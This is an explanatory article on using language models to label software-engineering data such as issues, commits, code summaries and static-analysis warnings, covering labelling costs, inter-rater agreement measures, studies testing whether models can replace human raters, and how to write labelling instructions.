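# Language models as labellers of software-engineering data: how it is done and how reliable the labels are

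## What labels are used for and how agreement between labellers is measured

Software projects produce a large written record. Users and developers file issues, short reports that describe a fault or ask for a change. Developers respond with commits, which are saved changes to the code, and often add tests that run the code and check the result. Sorting, filtering or counting this material requires labels. A label is a category, score or preference attached to an item, such as "bug" on an issue, "vulnerable" on a function, or "better" on one of two programs. People or simple rules used to supply the labels. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now supply many of them. A language model used this way is a model labeller.

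### Three uses of labels

One use of labels is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Wrong labels can mislead it. For example, an issue in Tomcat, a web server written in Java, reported an error on page files that were symbolic links. The project's database listed the issue as a feature request, but Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, relabelled it as a bug. The fix replaced a single method call. A classifier that predicts which files are likely to contain faults learns from the files that past bug fixes changed, so under the original label the repaired file would have counted as clean.

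Labels are also used to select or score the data that trains a code-writing model. In each training task, the model receives an issue and the project's code and writes a patch (a proposed change), which succeeds if it passes the tests. One task from Django, a Python web framework, is to deprecate a template filter named `length_is`. The tests accept a patch only if its warning message matches an exact wording that the issue doesn't include. Human annotators labelled these tests inadequate because a correct patch with a differently worded warning would fail. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which discusses this task, used labels from a language model to filter 5,000 tasks before training a coding model. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) applies a similar filter when collecting tasks and calibrates it against human-verified data. Labels can also be used more directly, as feedback during training.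 A judge, which is a model that labels quality or correctness, scores a program or picks the better of two, and training then pushes the code-writing model towards output that the judge rates more highly.

Researchers also use labels to count things. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examines the comments that review bots leave on code changes written by AI agents. Each comment received categories for its nature, type and civility, and scores from 1 to 10 for relevance, conciseness and clarity. Two authors labelled 200 randomly chosen comments by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.1 matched those labels closely, so the team had it label the remaining 7,132 comments. Only the totals matter in work like this, and errors partly cancel in a total if they fall evenly in both directions, but not if they lean one way.

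### Where labels came from and what they cost

The easiest labels to obtain are those people create in the course of their work, such as the category a reporter picks when filing an issue. Herzig and colleagues tested how reliable these labels are by re-reading 7,401 closed issues from five open-source Java projects, along with the discussions and, where necessary, the code changes. Of the issues filed as bugs, 33.8% were something else, such as a new feature, a documentation update, or a cleanup of working code. One issue filed as a bug in the search library Lucene required a new versioning mechanism. The true error rate may be higher, because the second author rechecked only the issues that the first had marked as misfiled.

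Automatic labelling rules carry over such errors or add new ones. A keyword rule labels a commit as a bug fix if its message contains "bug" or "fix", so it mislabels "fix typo in the manual". Senthilkumar and Menzies (2026) warn in *From Brittle to Robust* that labels of this kind are inconsistent unless someone validates them rigorously. Another rule finds the commits that resolved an issue filed as a bug and marks the files they changed as defective. On average, 39% of the files marked this way in the five Java projects had never had a bug.

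Having someone read every item takes far more time and money. Herzig and colleagues needed about four minutes per inspection, or 725 hours (90 working days) in total. For *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) paid thirty professional Java programmers $60 an hour to rate short English summaries of code. Each programmer covered 210 methods in around three and a half hours, so judging one method cost about a dollar. Students cost less or nothing, but *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) points out that results from students may not carry over to professional developers.

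Coding tasks take much longer to judge, because the labeller has to understand the project as well as the issue. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) had seven researchers label 840 tasks for how clear the issue was and how adequate the tests were. This took 882 person-hours, or 1.05 hours per task, and the team estimated that manual labelling costs about $100 a task. Their model labeller costs $5.10 per thousand tasks in model calls, excluding the cost of building it and checking its output.

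These cost estimates depend heavily on the assumed wage. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that labelling one agent trace, the log of the steps an AI agent took, costs $38. That covers about 115 minutes of work in total by five people at $20 an hour, while the wage implied by the *SPICE* figures is roughly $95 an hour. Some experts are scarce at any wage. Senthilkumar and Menzies cite panels that managed about 13 software-effort estimates an hour, and industrial experts who could rarely spare more than three hours a week. When the researchers negotiated longer sessions, the quality of the labels fell.

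### How a model labeller works

A model labeller receives a text prompt containing the item to label, the instructions and sometimes examples. Ahmed and colleagues reused the instructions written for human raters, with small changes. For the code-summary ratings, the prompt contained a Java method, its summary and a statement such as "Independent of other factors, I feel that the summary is accurate". It also listed four permitted answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the model returned one of them.

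In zero-shot labelling, the model works from instructions alone. Few-shot labelling adds labelled examples to the prompt, typically one to five, without retraining the model. The examples show the boundaries between categories and the form the answer should take. Ahmed and colleagues mostly used three examples, after the labels from early zero-shot trials had agreed poorly with those of human raters.

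Some models supply a probability with the label. A language model produces text in small pieces, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. If "agree" has a probability of 0.90 and "disagree" 0.08, software can store the 0.90 beside the label as a rough measure of confidence. The measure is rough because 0.90 is the probability that the model would produce that word, not the probability that the label is right. Someone still has to check whether labels with a probability of 0.90 are right nine times in ten.

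### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The usual way to assess labels is to have two labellers label the same items independently and compare the results. Suppose two people label 200 issue reports as "bug" or "not a bug". Both choose "bug" for 70 reports and "not a bug" for 90. Only the first person chooses "bug" for 25 reports, and only the second does for 15. They agree on 160 of the 200 reports, a raw agreement of 80%.

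Part of that agreement would arise even if neither had read a single report. The first person uses "bug" for 95 reports (47.5%) and the second for 85 (42.5%). If both handed out labels at random at those rates, they would coincide on "bug" for 0.475 × 0.425 = 20.2% of reports and on "not a bug" for 0.525 × 0.575 = 30.2%. Luck alone would give 50.4%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two people covered:

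kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one category is rare. Suppose two people search 1,000 functions for vulnerabilities. Both flag the same 20, each flags another 30 that the other does not, and both pass the remaining 920. Their raw agreement is 94%. But each person flags only 5% of the functions, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, and kappa is about 0.37. A labeller who passed every function without reading any would agree with either person on 95% of them, more than the two agree with each other, but would have a kappa of 0.

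Precision and recall show the same weakness. Both treat one set of labels as the reference. Of the items a labeller gives a certain label, precision is the share that also have it in the reference. Of the items that have the label in the reference, recall is the share that the labeller also gives it. If the second person's labels are the reference, the first person's precision and recall on vulnerable functions are both 20 out of 50.

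| | 200 issue reports ("bug") | 1,000 functions ("vulnerable") |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 70 | 20 |
| Only the first yes | 25 | 30 |
| Only the second yes | 15 | 30 |
| Both no | 90 | 920 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 50.4% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Precision of the first person | 74% | 40% |
| Recall of the first person | 82% | 40% |

Researchers differ on how to interpret a low kappa when one category is rare. *AgentStripes* (2026), which uses language models to rate the maturity of AI agents, treats it as partly an artefact of the dominant category and also reports other measures of agreement. That is reasonable if the overall error rate matters most. For someone looking for the vulnerable functions, though, the kappa of 0.37 is less misleading, since the two people agree on only 20 of the 80 functions that at least one of them flagged. Readers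 can calculate whichever measure they need from the four counts, but not from a percentage or a kappa alone.

Percentage agreement also depends on the number of categories. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people sorted 88 research papers into 22 kinds of software-engineering problem and, separately, into three research postures. They agreed on the problem for 65.9% of the papers and on the posture for 86.4%. The kappas were much closer, at 0.624 and 0.680, because two people are less likely to agree by chance with 22 categories than with three.

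Cohen's kappa compares exactly two labellers on the items that both have labelled. In one dataset that Ahmed and colleagues reused, six people had divided up sentences from requirements documents so unevenly that some pairs of labellers had none in common. Krippendorff's alpha can be used on such data. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is calculated from every pair of labels on the same item, regardless of who gave them, and excludes items with a single label. Expected disagreement is what would result from shuffling all the labels across the items. Alpha can also weight disagreements by distance, so that scores of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5.

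Rare categories are a problem for alpha too. Oliva and colleagues chose it partly because, in their view, it accommodates imbalance that can make kappa misleadingly low, but for the 1,000 functions above, alpha is also 0.37. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), people and models labelled how language-technology papers report their use of human annotators, and several categories had high raw agreement but low alpha. For rare categories, alpha can even drop below zero. For example, if two people each flag ten items in a thousand and have none in common, they agree on 98% of the items and alpha is slightly negative.

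Verbal grades for agreement scores, such as "substantial", deserve some caution because the scales conflict. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* calls a kappa of 0.72 between people and a model "substantial". Oliva and colleagues apply a scale to alpha on which "substantial" starts at 0.80 and anything below about two-thirds is poor.

### Agreement and correctness

Kappa and alpha measure how much labellers agree with one another, so labellers who make the same mistake still count as agreeing. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two labellers have a raw agreement of 80%, at least one label is wrong on each of the other 20% of items. Both labellers could also be wrong on any number of the items they agree on.

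SWE-bench, a collection of coding tasks drawn from real issues in Python projects, shows how many flaws can remain after labellers agree. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how unfair its tests were, and OpenAI dropped any task that received a 2 or a 3 from any of them. All three had therefore passed each of the 500 tasks in the final set. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 of these tasks and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch fails unless it uses that name. OpenAI had picked the 138 because its o3 model did not solve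 them consistently, so the rate does not carry over to all 500. But the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the whole set was flawed after three developers had passed it.

The flawed tests also produce wrong execution labels, which come from running code rather than from anyone's opinion. A test suite that rejects correct patches labels them "wrong" every time. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

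When people's labels serve as the reference, their errors also make it harder to tell how accurate a model is. Suppose a person labels 85% of yes-or-no items correctly and errs at random on the rest. A perfect labeller would match only 85% of that person's labels. A labeller that is 90% accurate would match 78%, and one that is 80% accurate would match 71%, so a real difference of ten points shrinks to seven. If the person is right only 70% of the time, the same two labellers would match 66% and 62%, a difference that a small sample will often fail to detect.

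Agreement on labels for coding tasks is fairly low. Oliva and colleagues computed alphas of 0.21 to 0.24 for issue clarity and 0.41 for test adequacy among the developers who labelled SWE-bench Verified. Their own team trained for a week and met weekly to discuss conflicts. Its weekly alphas were slightly better for clarity, at 0.24 to 0.46, but no better for tests, at just below zero to 0.39. When labellers disagree this much, the rule for combining their labels can change the reference label. For example, if three developers rate a task's clarity 0, 1 and 2, the task is unfit under OpenAI's rule, which takes the most severe label, but acceptable under the majority vote that Oliva and colleagues used to test their model labeller.

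Raters sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a Java method that prints two messages when it receives a file-status event. Its machine-written summary is "called when file status information has been received". Asked whether the summary was accurate, one rater agreed, one disagreed and one strongly disagreed. GPT-4 gave the same answer as the first. It is hard to say what would make any of these answers correct, and a fourth or fifth rater would mostly show in more detail how opinions differ.

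For this reason, researchers usually compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) did so for 14 text-labelling studies, on subjects such as negative campaigning. In the seven studies where people agreed more, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and all but one of the models had an alpha with people of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the average between people was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A model's low score may therefore be due more to the question than to the model.

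A model can agree with people more than they agree with one another. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, the best model's agreement with people was 79.9%, while agreement between people was 79.2%. The model may be more accurate than the people. Two people who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 74.5% of yes-or-no items, while a perfect labeller would agree with each of them on 85%. Alternatively, the model may have learned a mistake that most people make. Agreement figures cannot tell these explanations apart. Doing so requires better reference labels than one hurried reading provides, for instance from an audit sample, which is a random sample of items that people label independently of the model.

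## Deciding whether a language model can take over a labelling task

Running code can settle some labels. For example, running a function on inputs with known answers is a more direct way to check its output than asking a model to predict the result from the text. In the research that *AgentStripes* reviews, judges of code correctness agreed only weakly with test outcomes. Execution is therefore worth considering first, both for research data and for training feedback. It requires tests, which someone has to write or find, and a working environment for the code.

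Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs that nobody tried. Passing tests also reveals little about whether the code is readable, secure or easy to maintain.

Other labels are partly mechanical. Static analysers scan code without running it and warn about likely mistakes. In one dataset, a warning is "closed" if the analyser reported it in one version of a project but not in a later one, and "open" if it appears in both. It is "unknown" if the file has disappeared or changed so much that nobody can tell. Running the analyser on both versions shows whether the warning went away, but someone still has to read the change to see whether it fixed the problem. Ahmed and colleagues gave language models this reading task and nine others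 in a study that first appeared in 2024 and was published at the Mining Software Repositories conference in 2025.

### Ten tasks that people had already labelled

The study needed datasets that still contained each person's individual ratings. These are hard to find, because many published datasets keep only the final label after the raters have settled their disagreements. Ahmed and colleagues found five:

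- **Code summaries.** The programmers hired by Haque and colleagues had rated 420 summaries on four questions: whether the summary was accurate, whether it contained all the important information (adequacy), whether it contained only necessary information (conciseness), and whether it was similar to a second summary.
- **Variable names.** Eleven people had rated 40 variables on how well the name fitted the value. A variable called `name` that holds the number 2.5 is confusing, while one called `done` that holds `False` is not.
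- **Causality.** The question was whether a sentence from a requirements document expresses a cause and its effect. The study used 1,000 sentences.
- **Function similarity.** For 786 pairs of Java methods, people had judged separately whether the two had similar goals, operations and effects.
- **Static-analysis warnings.** Two people had labelled each warning as open, closed or unknown. The study used 200 warnings.

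Six models labelled the same items: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral. Their prompts contained a few labelled examples and the human raters' instructions, with two statements reworded to remove a negation. Early zero-shot trials went badly, even on tasks where the few-shot prompts later did very well, but the paper gives no figures for those trials.

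For every pair of labellers, the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha on the items both had labelled. The table shows the averages. It covers only GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, because the other three models were biased towards particular answers. Llama 3, for instance, did not use the two middle options when rating summaries.

| Task | Human-human | Human-model | Model-model |
|---|---|---|---|
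| Summary accuracy | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Summary adequacy | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Summary conciseness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Summary similarity | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Name-value consistency | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Causality | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Function goals | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Function operations | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Function effects | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Static-analysis warnings | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

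On function similarity and variable names, the models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. On summary accuracy, they agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other. The models failed most clearly on static-analysis warnings, where they agreed with neither the people nor one another. The two people agreed at 0.80 on these warnings, so the task was clear enough to them.

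### The two-step rule

Two of the three columns require human labels, which are the expense a researcher hopes to avoid. The model-model column requires only models. Across the ten tasks it tends to rise with the human-model column: the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the tasks on the two measures, is 0.65. Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a rule for deciding how much to delegate:

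1. Write three or four labelled examples, have several strong models label all the items, and calculate the alpha between the models. If it exceeds 0.5, a model can supply one of the human ratings that each item would otherwise receive.
2. If it is lower, let a model supply that one rating only on the items where it gives its answer a high probability.

To estimate the savings, the researchers ranked the items in each task by the probability GPT-4 assigned to its answer. Starting with the highest, they replaced one randomly chosen human rating per item with GPT-4's and recalculated alpha as the share of replaced items grew. They considered the replacement safe as long as alpha's change from the human-only value was not statistically significant.

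By this standard, GPT-4 could supply one rating on every item in seven of the ten tasks. That saves a third of the work when each item has three ratings, but only 9% for the variable names, which had eleven. For summary similarity, GPT-4 could replace one rating on half the items, saving 16.5% of the work. The figures are surprisingly high for the two tasks that fail the first step, at 60% of the items for causality (30% of the work) and 50% for static-analysis warnings (25%). GPT-4's probability stayed at around 0.80 on roughly those shares of the items before it began to fall, which suggests where to put the cut-off.

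### Model-model agreement as a screen

The correlation of 0.65 is based on only ten tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.9. The tasks aren't independent, since four use the same set of summaries and three use the same set of method pairs. Much of the correlation comes from the two tasks with low model-model agreement. Among the eight tasks above the 0.5 threshold, the correlation falls to about 0.42, and human-model alpha ranges from 0.21 to 0.77. Any threshold between 0.39 and 0.66 would divide the ten tasks in the same way, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that 0.5 may not suit other data.

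Two of the tasks that pass the screen are doubtful. On conciseness, the models agreed with each other at 0.74 but with people at only 0.21. The researchers treat this as an outlier and note that the human ratings were inconsistent, since people agreed with each other at only 0.24. That explains the result, but the screen is still unreliable here because it is supposed to work before anyone has collected human ratings. On summary similarity, the model-model alpha of 0.68 would allow a model to replace one human rating on every item, but the study's replacement experiment supported this for only half of the items.

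Shared mistakes are a particular risk with models because they learn from overlapping text, so a misreading common in that text may appear in all of them. Baltes and colleagues, including Christoph Treude, who also co-wrote the ten-task study, criticise the 0.5 threshold for being well below the agreement researchers accept between people. They suggest that three models should meet the standard required of human raters, such as an alpha above 0.8, and that experts should also check a sample. Only one of the ten tasks, function goals, would pass at 0.8. But the human raters fell short of 0.8 on eight of the ten, so a strict threshold would rule out much of the human labelling too.

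*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a more extreme case from astronomy, in which people and models labelled the outcomes of 90 items. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.17. Two frontier models from different companies agreed at 0.60, giving the same label to 67 of the 90 items, and every pair of models agreed more closely than any model did with a person. Those two models would have passed a 0.5 screen on a task where people agreed only slightly more than chance. The researchers concluded that they needed fewer categories with checkable conditions, and a minimum level of human agreement before scoring any judge.

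Agreement between models is more useful for rejecting tasks than for accepting them, because frequent disagreement on a question with a right answer means frequent errors. One strong model may still be adequate when the others are poor, so a low score is a reason to check each model individually before rejecting the task. A high score shows only that the models label the items similarly.

### Evidence from newer models

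The models in the ten-task study are now more than two years old, and no one appears to have rerun the tasks with models from 2025 or 2026. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, first released in September 2026, is the recent study closest in design, and it replicates the labelling from 14 political science studies. For each study, three doctoral students and 13 models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, answered one yes-or-no question about 100 randomly chosen texts. The students and models received the same written instructions, and the students did not discuss difficult cases.

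Models agreed with people more where people agreed more with one another, and only Mistral 7B, the oldest model, fell clearly behind. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed on a text, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the students, which supports the idea that disagreement between models signals a difficult item.

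Some of that difficulty came from the instructions. For one question, about an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha between human labellers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, though two of the smaller models got worse. A poor result in a trial may therefore mean that the categories need rewriting, which takes less effort than leaving the whole job to people.

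This is encouraging, but it doesn't overturn the failures in the ten-task study. None of the 14 questions required understanding code. The students also had no training or practice round, so matching them is easier than matching an experienced team. The pattern also doesn't fit the static-analysis warnings, where people agreed closely and models did not. Newer models might have closed that gap, or the task might be hard for models in a way that political texts are not, and only rerunning it with newer models could show which.

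In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the related task of deciding whether a static-analysis warning is genuine or a false alarm. They tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, on four sets of warnings that they had labelled by hand, giving the models the relevant lines of code and a description of the coding rule. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the datasets.

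On one set of warnings, from the code of the Tomcat web server, the three models were right 61% to 68% of the time, below the top of that range. Always answering "false alarm" would have done about as well as the weakest model, since 61.5% of the warnings were false alarms. On the same analyser's warnings about code snippets from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the models were right 89% to 95% of the time, compared with 70.5% for always answering "false alarm".

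The model's accuracy depended heavily on the type of warning. On the snippets, o4-mini was right about 101 of 105 warnings that a comment was missing. On the Tomcat code, it was right about only 21 of 45 warnings under the Law of Demeter, a design rule against reaching through one object to use another. Deciding whether a comment is missing usually requires reading only one line of code, while a Law of Demeter warning can depend on lines scattered across a file. An average over all warnings would hide this difference, so a trial should report results for each category separately. A researcher might then give the missing-comment warnings to the model and the others to people.

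### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

The savings in the ten-task study depend on finding no significant change in agreement, which is weak evidence that agreement stayed the same. A smaller study makes it easier to declare a model safe to use, because with few items the confidence interval is wide and even a large drop in agreement can fall inside it. The variable-name task has only 40 items, and Ahmed and colleagues note that its interval is much wider than the others.

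In a non-inferiority test, the researcher first decides how much worse than human raters the model may be, and the model passes only if the data show that the gap is smaller. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed such a test because an agreement score alone gives no yes-or-no answer. The test leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining raters about as well as that person did. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the raters. On one set of machine-written summaries, most of the models tested passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency, so passing on one question does not mean that a model will pass on another question about the same items.

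That version needs the same people to have labelled all the test items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test starts from items that have at least three human labels each, and works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and take three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three.
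3. Calculate alpha for both versions, and repeat the process several hundred times.
4. Pass the model if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the mixed version's alpha is above the human alpha minus a margin.

The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). The model may therefore lower alpha by up to 0.06 when the human alpha is 0.40, but by only 0.02 when it is 0.80. The causality and static-analysis tasks have two ratings per item, so they would need more human labels before anyone could apply the test.

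Omar and colleagues tried 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, none of them from software engineering. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. Examples in the prompt made little difference overall, with 37.3% of the combinations passing without them and 35.3% with them. The poor zero-shot results in the ten-task study may therefore be due more to the models of 2024 than to zero-shot labelling itself.

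High agreement between people did not guarantee that a model could replace one of them. On a dataset about loneliness, human labellers reached an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of their labels with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best. This resembles the static-analysis result and shows that current models can still miss distinctions that people find easy.

Some evidence suggests that the test gives correct results. In one image dataset with independent reference labels, people matched those labels 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. However, the test cannot rule out errors that people and models share, and it becomes meaningless when people barely agree with each other. Even random labels can pass when the human alpha is below about 0.1, so Omar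 and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is 0.2 or above.

About 100 items are often enough to decide whether a model can take over a labelling task. With at least three human labels per item, that means at least 300 labels. This is affordable for code summaries, at roughly a dollar per label, but coding tasks that take an hour each to assess would require at least 300 hours of work.

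### Replacing one rater or all of them

Passing such a test supports replacing one of several people. Many projects want to replace all of them, but agreement scores become misleading as models replace more of the people. For summary conciseness, the average pairwise alpha among three raters is 0.24 with three people, 0.22 with one model and two people, 0.39 with two models and one person, and 0.74 with three models. The labels appear three times as reliable with three models as with three people, although the models' agreement with people has not improved.

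Ahmed and colleagues advise against full replacement for this reason. They also tested whether GPT-4 could replace all human raters on the items where it was most confident, by comparing its labels with the majority of human ratings. For function similarity, they found a confidence level above which GPT-4 always matched the majority. In the other datasets, some labels differed from the majority even among the 10% in which GPT-4 was most confident.

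Whether a model that matches one typical rater is good enough depends on how the labels will be used. Its labels may be enough where a project would have used one rater per item anyway, but they are worse than a vote among three people. Labelling errors also matter less for totals than for individual labels. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* reports a kappa of 0.72 between people and the model on 350 randomly chosen cases, and takes this as support for studying the overall distribution of research topics. That is a weaker claim than saying any particular paper has the right label.

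A project that intends to use a model alone can first run a trial for each labelling task. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, ran such trials before labelling its full dataset. For each task, it compared 9 to 11 models and two to four prompt wordings against 100 items labelled by people. It excluded some models because they were too expensive or returned invalid labels.

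A trial like this can involve up to 44 combinations of model and wording. With 100 items, a labeller that is right 80% of the time can easily score anywhere from 72% to 88%, so luck probably makes the best-scoring combination look more accurate than it is. Testing that combination on a second set of human-labelled items gives a fairer estimate.

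## Writing the labelling instructions and testing how stable the answers are

People who label together can settle unclear points as they go, as the *SPICE* team did in weekly meetings. A model labeller usually gets one item at a time, with only the prompt and its training to guide it, so the instructions have to cover those points in advance.

### Repairing a vague instruction

Commits make a useful example because even developers struggle to sort them. Many projects follow Conventional Commits, which requires each commit message to start with a type, such as "feat" for a new feature, "fix" for a bug fix or "refactor" for a change to the code's structure. The specification defines only "feat" and "fix", as *ComBeautify* (2026) points out, and projects differ on the rest. *A First Look at Conventional Commits Classification* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that confusion over types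 was the most common problem in 194 GitHub issues and 100 Stack Overflow questions about the convention. For example, a developer working on the database InfluxDB labelled a commit as a feature with the message "feat(storage): remove unnecessary lines from verify-wal test". Zeng and colleagues consider it a refactoring because it only removes lines.

Suppose a researcher gives a model this commit and asks, "Is this a bug fix, a feature or a refactoring?" The model might answer "feature" because of the prefix or "refactoring" because of the change itself. Other commits would cause other problems: a correction to the manual fits none of the three categories, and some commits fix a bug and add a feature at once. A repaired instruction could read:

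> Label the commit by what its code change does.
>
> - bug fix: corrects behaviour that was wrong before this commit
> - feature: lets users or other programs do something they could not do before
> - refactoring: reorganises or removes code without changing what the program does
> - other: anything else, such as documentation or a pure speed-up
> - unclear: the material below does not settle the question
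>
> Ignore any type at the start of the message, such as "feat:". Removing redundant lines from a test counts as refactoring. If a commit does several things, choose the first that applies: bug fix, feature, refactoring, other.
>
> Material: the commit message, the full code change and the linked issue, if there is one.
>
> Return only this JSON object: {"evidence": "the lines that decide the label", "label": "one of the five labels above"}

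Under these rules the InfluxDB commit is a refactoring, but other rules might class it as a test change. *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering* (Al Hasan, Quadir and Tawhid, 2026) includes a "test" category for commits that change only test files. Its prompt also ranks features above bug fixes. That could suit a list of new features, but someone collecting bug fixes to train a fault predictor would lose every fix that was committed together with a feature.

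### Definitions and borderline rules

*Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026) uses a template that gives each category a definition, an inclusion rule, an exclusion rule and an example. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), which labels emails about Apache software projects, adapts instructions written for people to a model by tightening the definitions and adding negative examples, which are near misses that don't belong in the category.

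Exclusion rules matter most where definitions overlap. The commit-labelling prompt in *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) defines "build" as changes that affect the build system and "chore" as changes to the build process or auxiliary tools, so a change to a build script fits both. *CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,160 commits of ten types, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, labelled 63.8% correctly. The models often confused "build", "chore" and "ci" (the configuration of automated builds and tests), and often labelled bug fixes, style changes and speed-ups as refactorings.

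A pilot helps because it is hard to anticipate every borderline case. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used trial judgements from models to find ambiguous boundaries between categories. Its judges could also choose "other" and explain what the categories had missed, and the researchers read those cases before revising the definitions. *Between the Commits* (2026) found a typical problem while sorting a developer's instructions to an AI coding assistant. "Go ahead with Phase A" sounds like a request for new code, but it may be a continuation of existing work if an earlier conversation had already settled the whole design. Either label is defensible, so the labelling instructions have to specify which one to use.

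*A Framework for Using LLMs for Repository Mining Studies* (2024) recommends having people and a model label the same pilot sample, then revising the prompt until they agree well enough. It also recommends short, simple instructions, so a new rule is justified only if it fixes a mistake that actually occurred.

### The "unclear" option, context and output format

An "unclear" option lets the model pass doubtful items to a person, but it can also change the model's answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three lightweight models logic questions whose answer was always "true" or "false". Adding "unknown" as an option cut accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Adding an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect.

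Without the "unknown" option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had avoided, compared with 79% of all the questions. The avoided questions were therefore somewhat harder than average, but the models could answer many of them. On multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "unknown" made little difference. Running the pilot with and without an "unclear" option shows whether it leads the model to avoid items it could label correctly.

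The model needs whatever context an expert would look up. Whether a change is a bug fix depends on what the program was supposed to do, and the linked issue may be the only place that explains it. To predict the type that a project's own developers would choose, the model also needs that project's definitions in the prompt. More context doesn't always help. When Wan and colleagues added a list of the functions and classes that each commit changed, accuracy rose by one point for one model and fell by one to two points for three others.

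Labelled examples are another addition to test. Al Hasan and colleagues tried three open models on 3,200 InfluxDB commits, and adding examples raised average accuracy from 43.1% to 53.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from Mistral-7B, which went from 33.6% to 61.5%, while the other two models gained about a point each. Mistral's gain is doubtful because its average precision was only 38%, about what a model would score by giving every commit the same label in a sample where that label was right 61.5% of the time. The reference labels may also be unreliable, since they were the developers' own commit types, from the same project as the mislabelled "feat" commit.

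A fixed output format lets software read the labels and reject any that are not allowed. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked language models to compare two answers to a programming task and end with a verdict in a fixed format. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model specialised in code, returned a usable verdict on 99.2% of the items, while Qwen3-4B, a general model of similar size, did so on 44.4%. Qwen3-4B often kept writing until it ran out of space, or started solving the programming task itself. Its accuracy figures leave out the items without a verdict, so they may be too favourable. Anyone reporting a model's accuracy should also report how many items it failed to label.

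### Repeating the item and swapping the order

The simplest stability test is to submit the same items twice, in separate conversations and with the settings planned for the real run. One important setting is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran identical prompts five times on general text tasks. Agreement between the runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers), was 0.89 with the temperature close to zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

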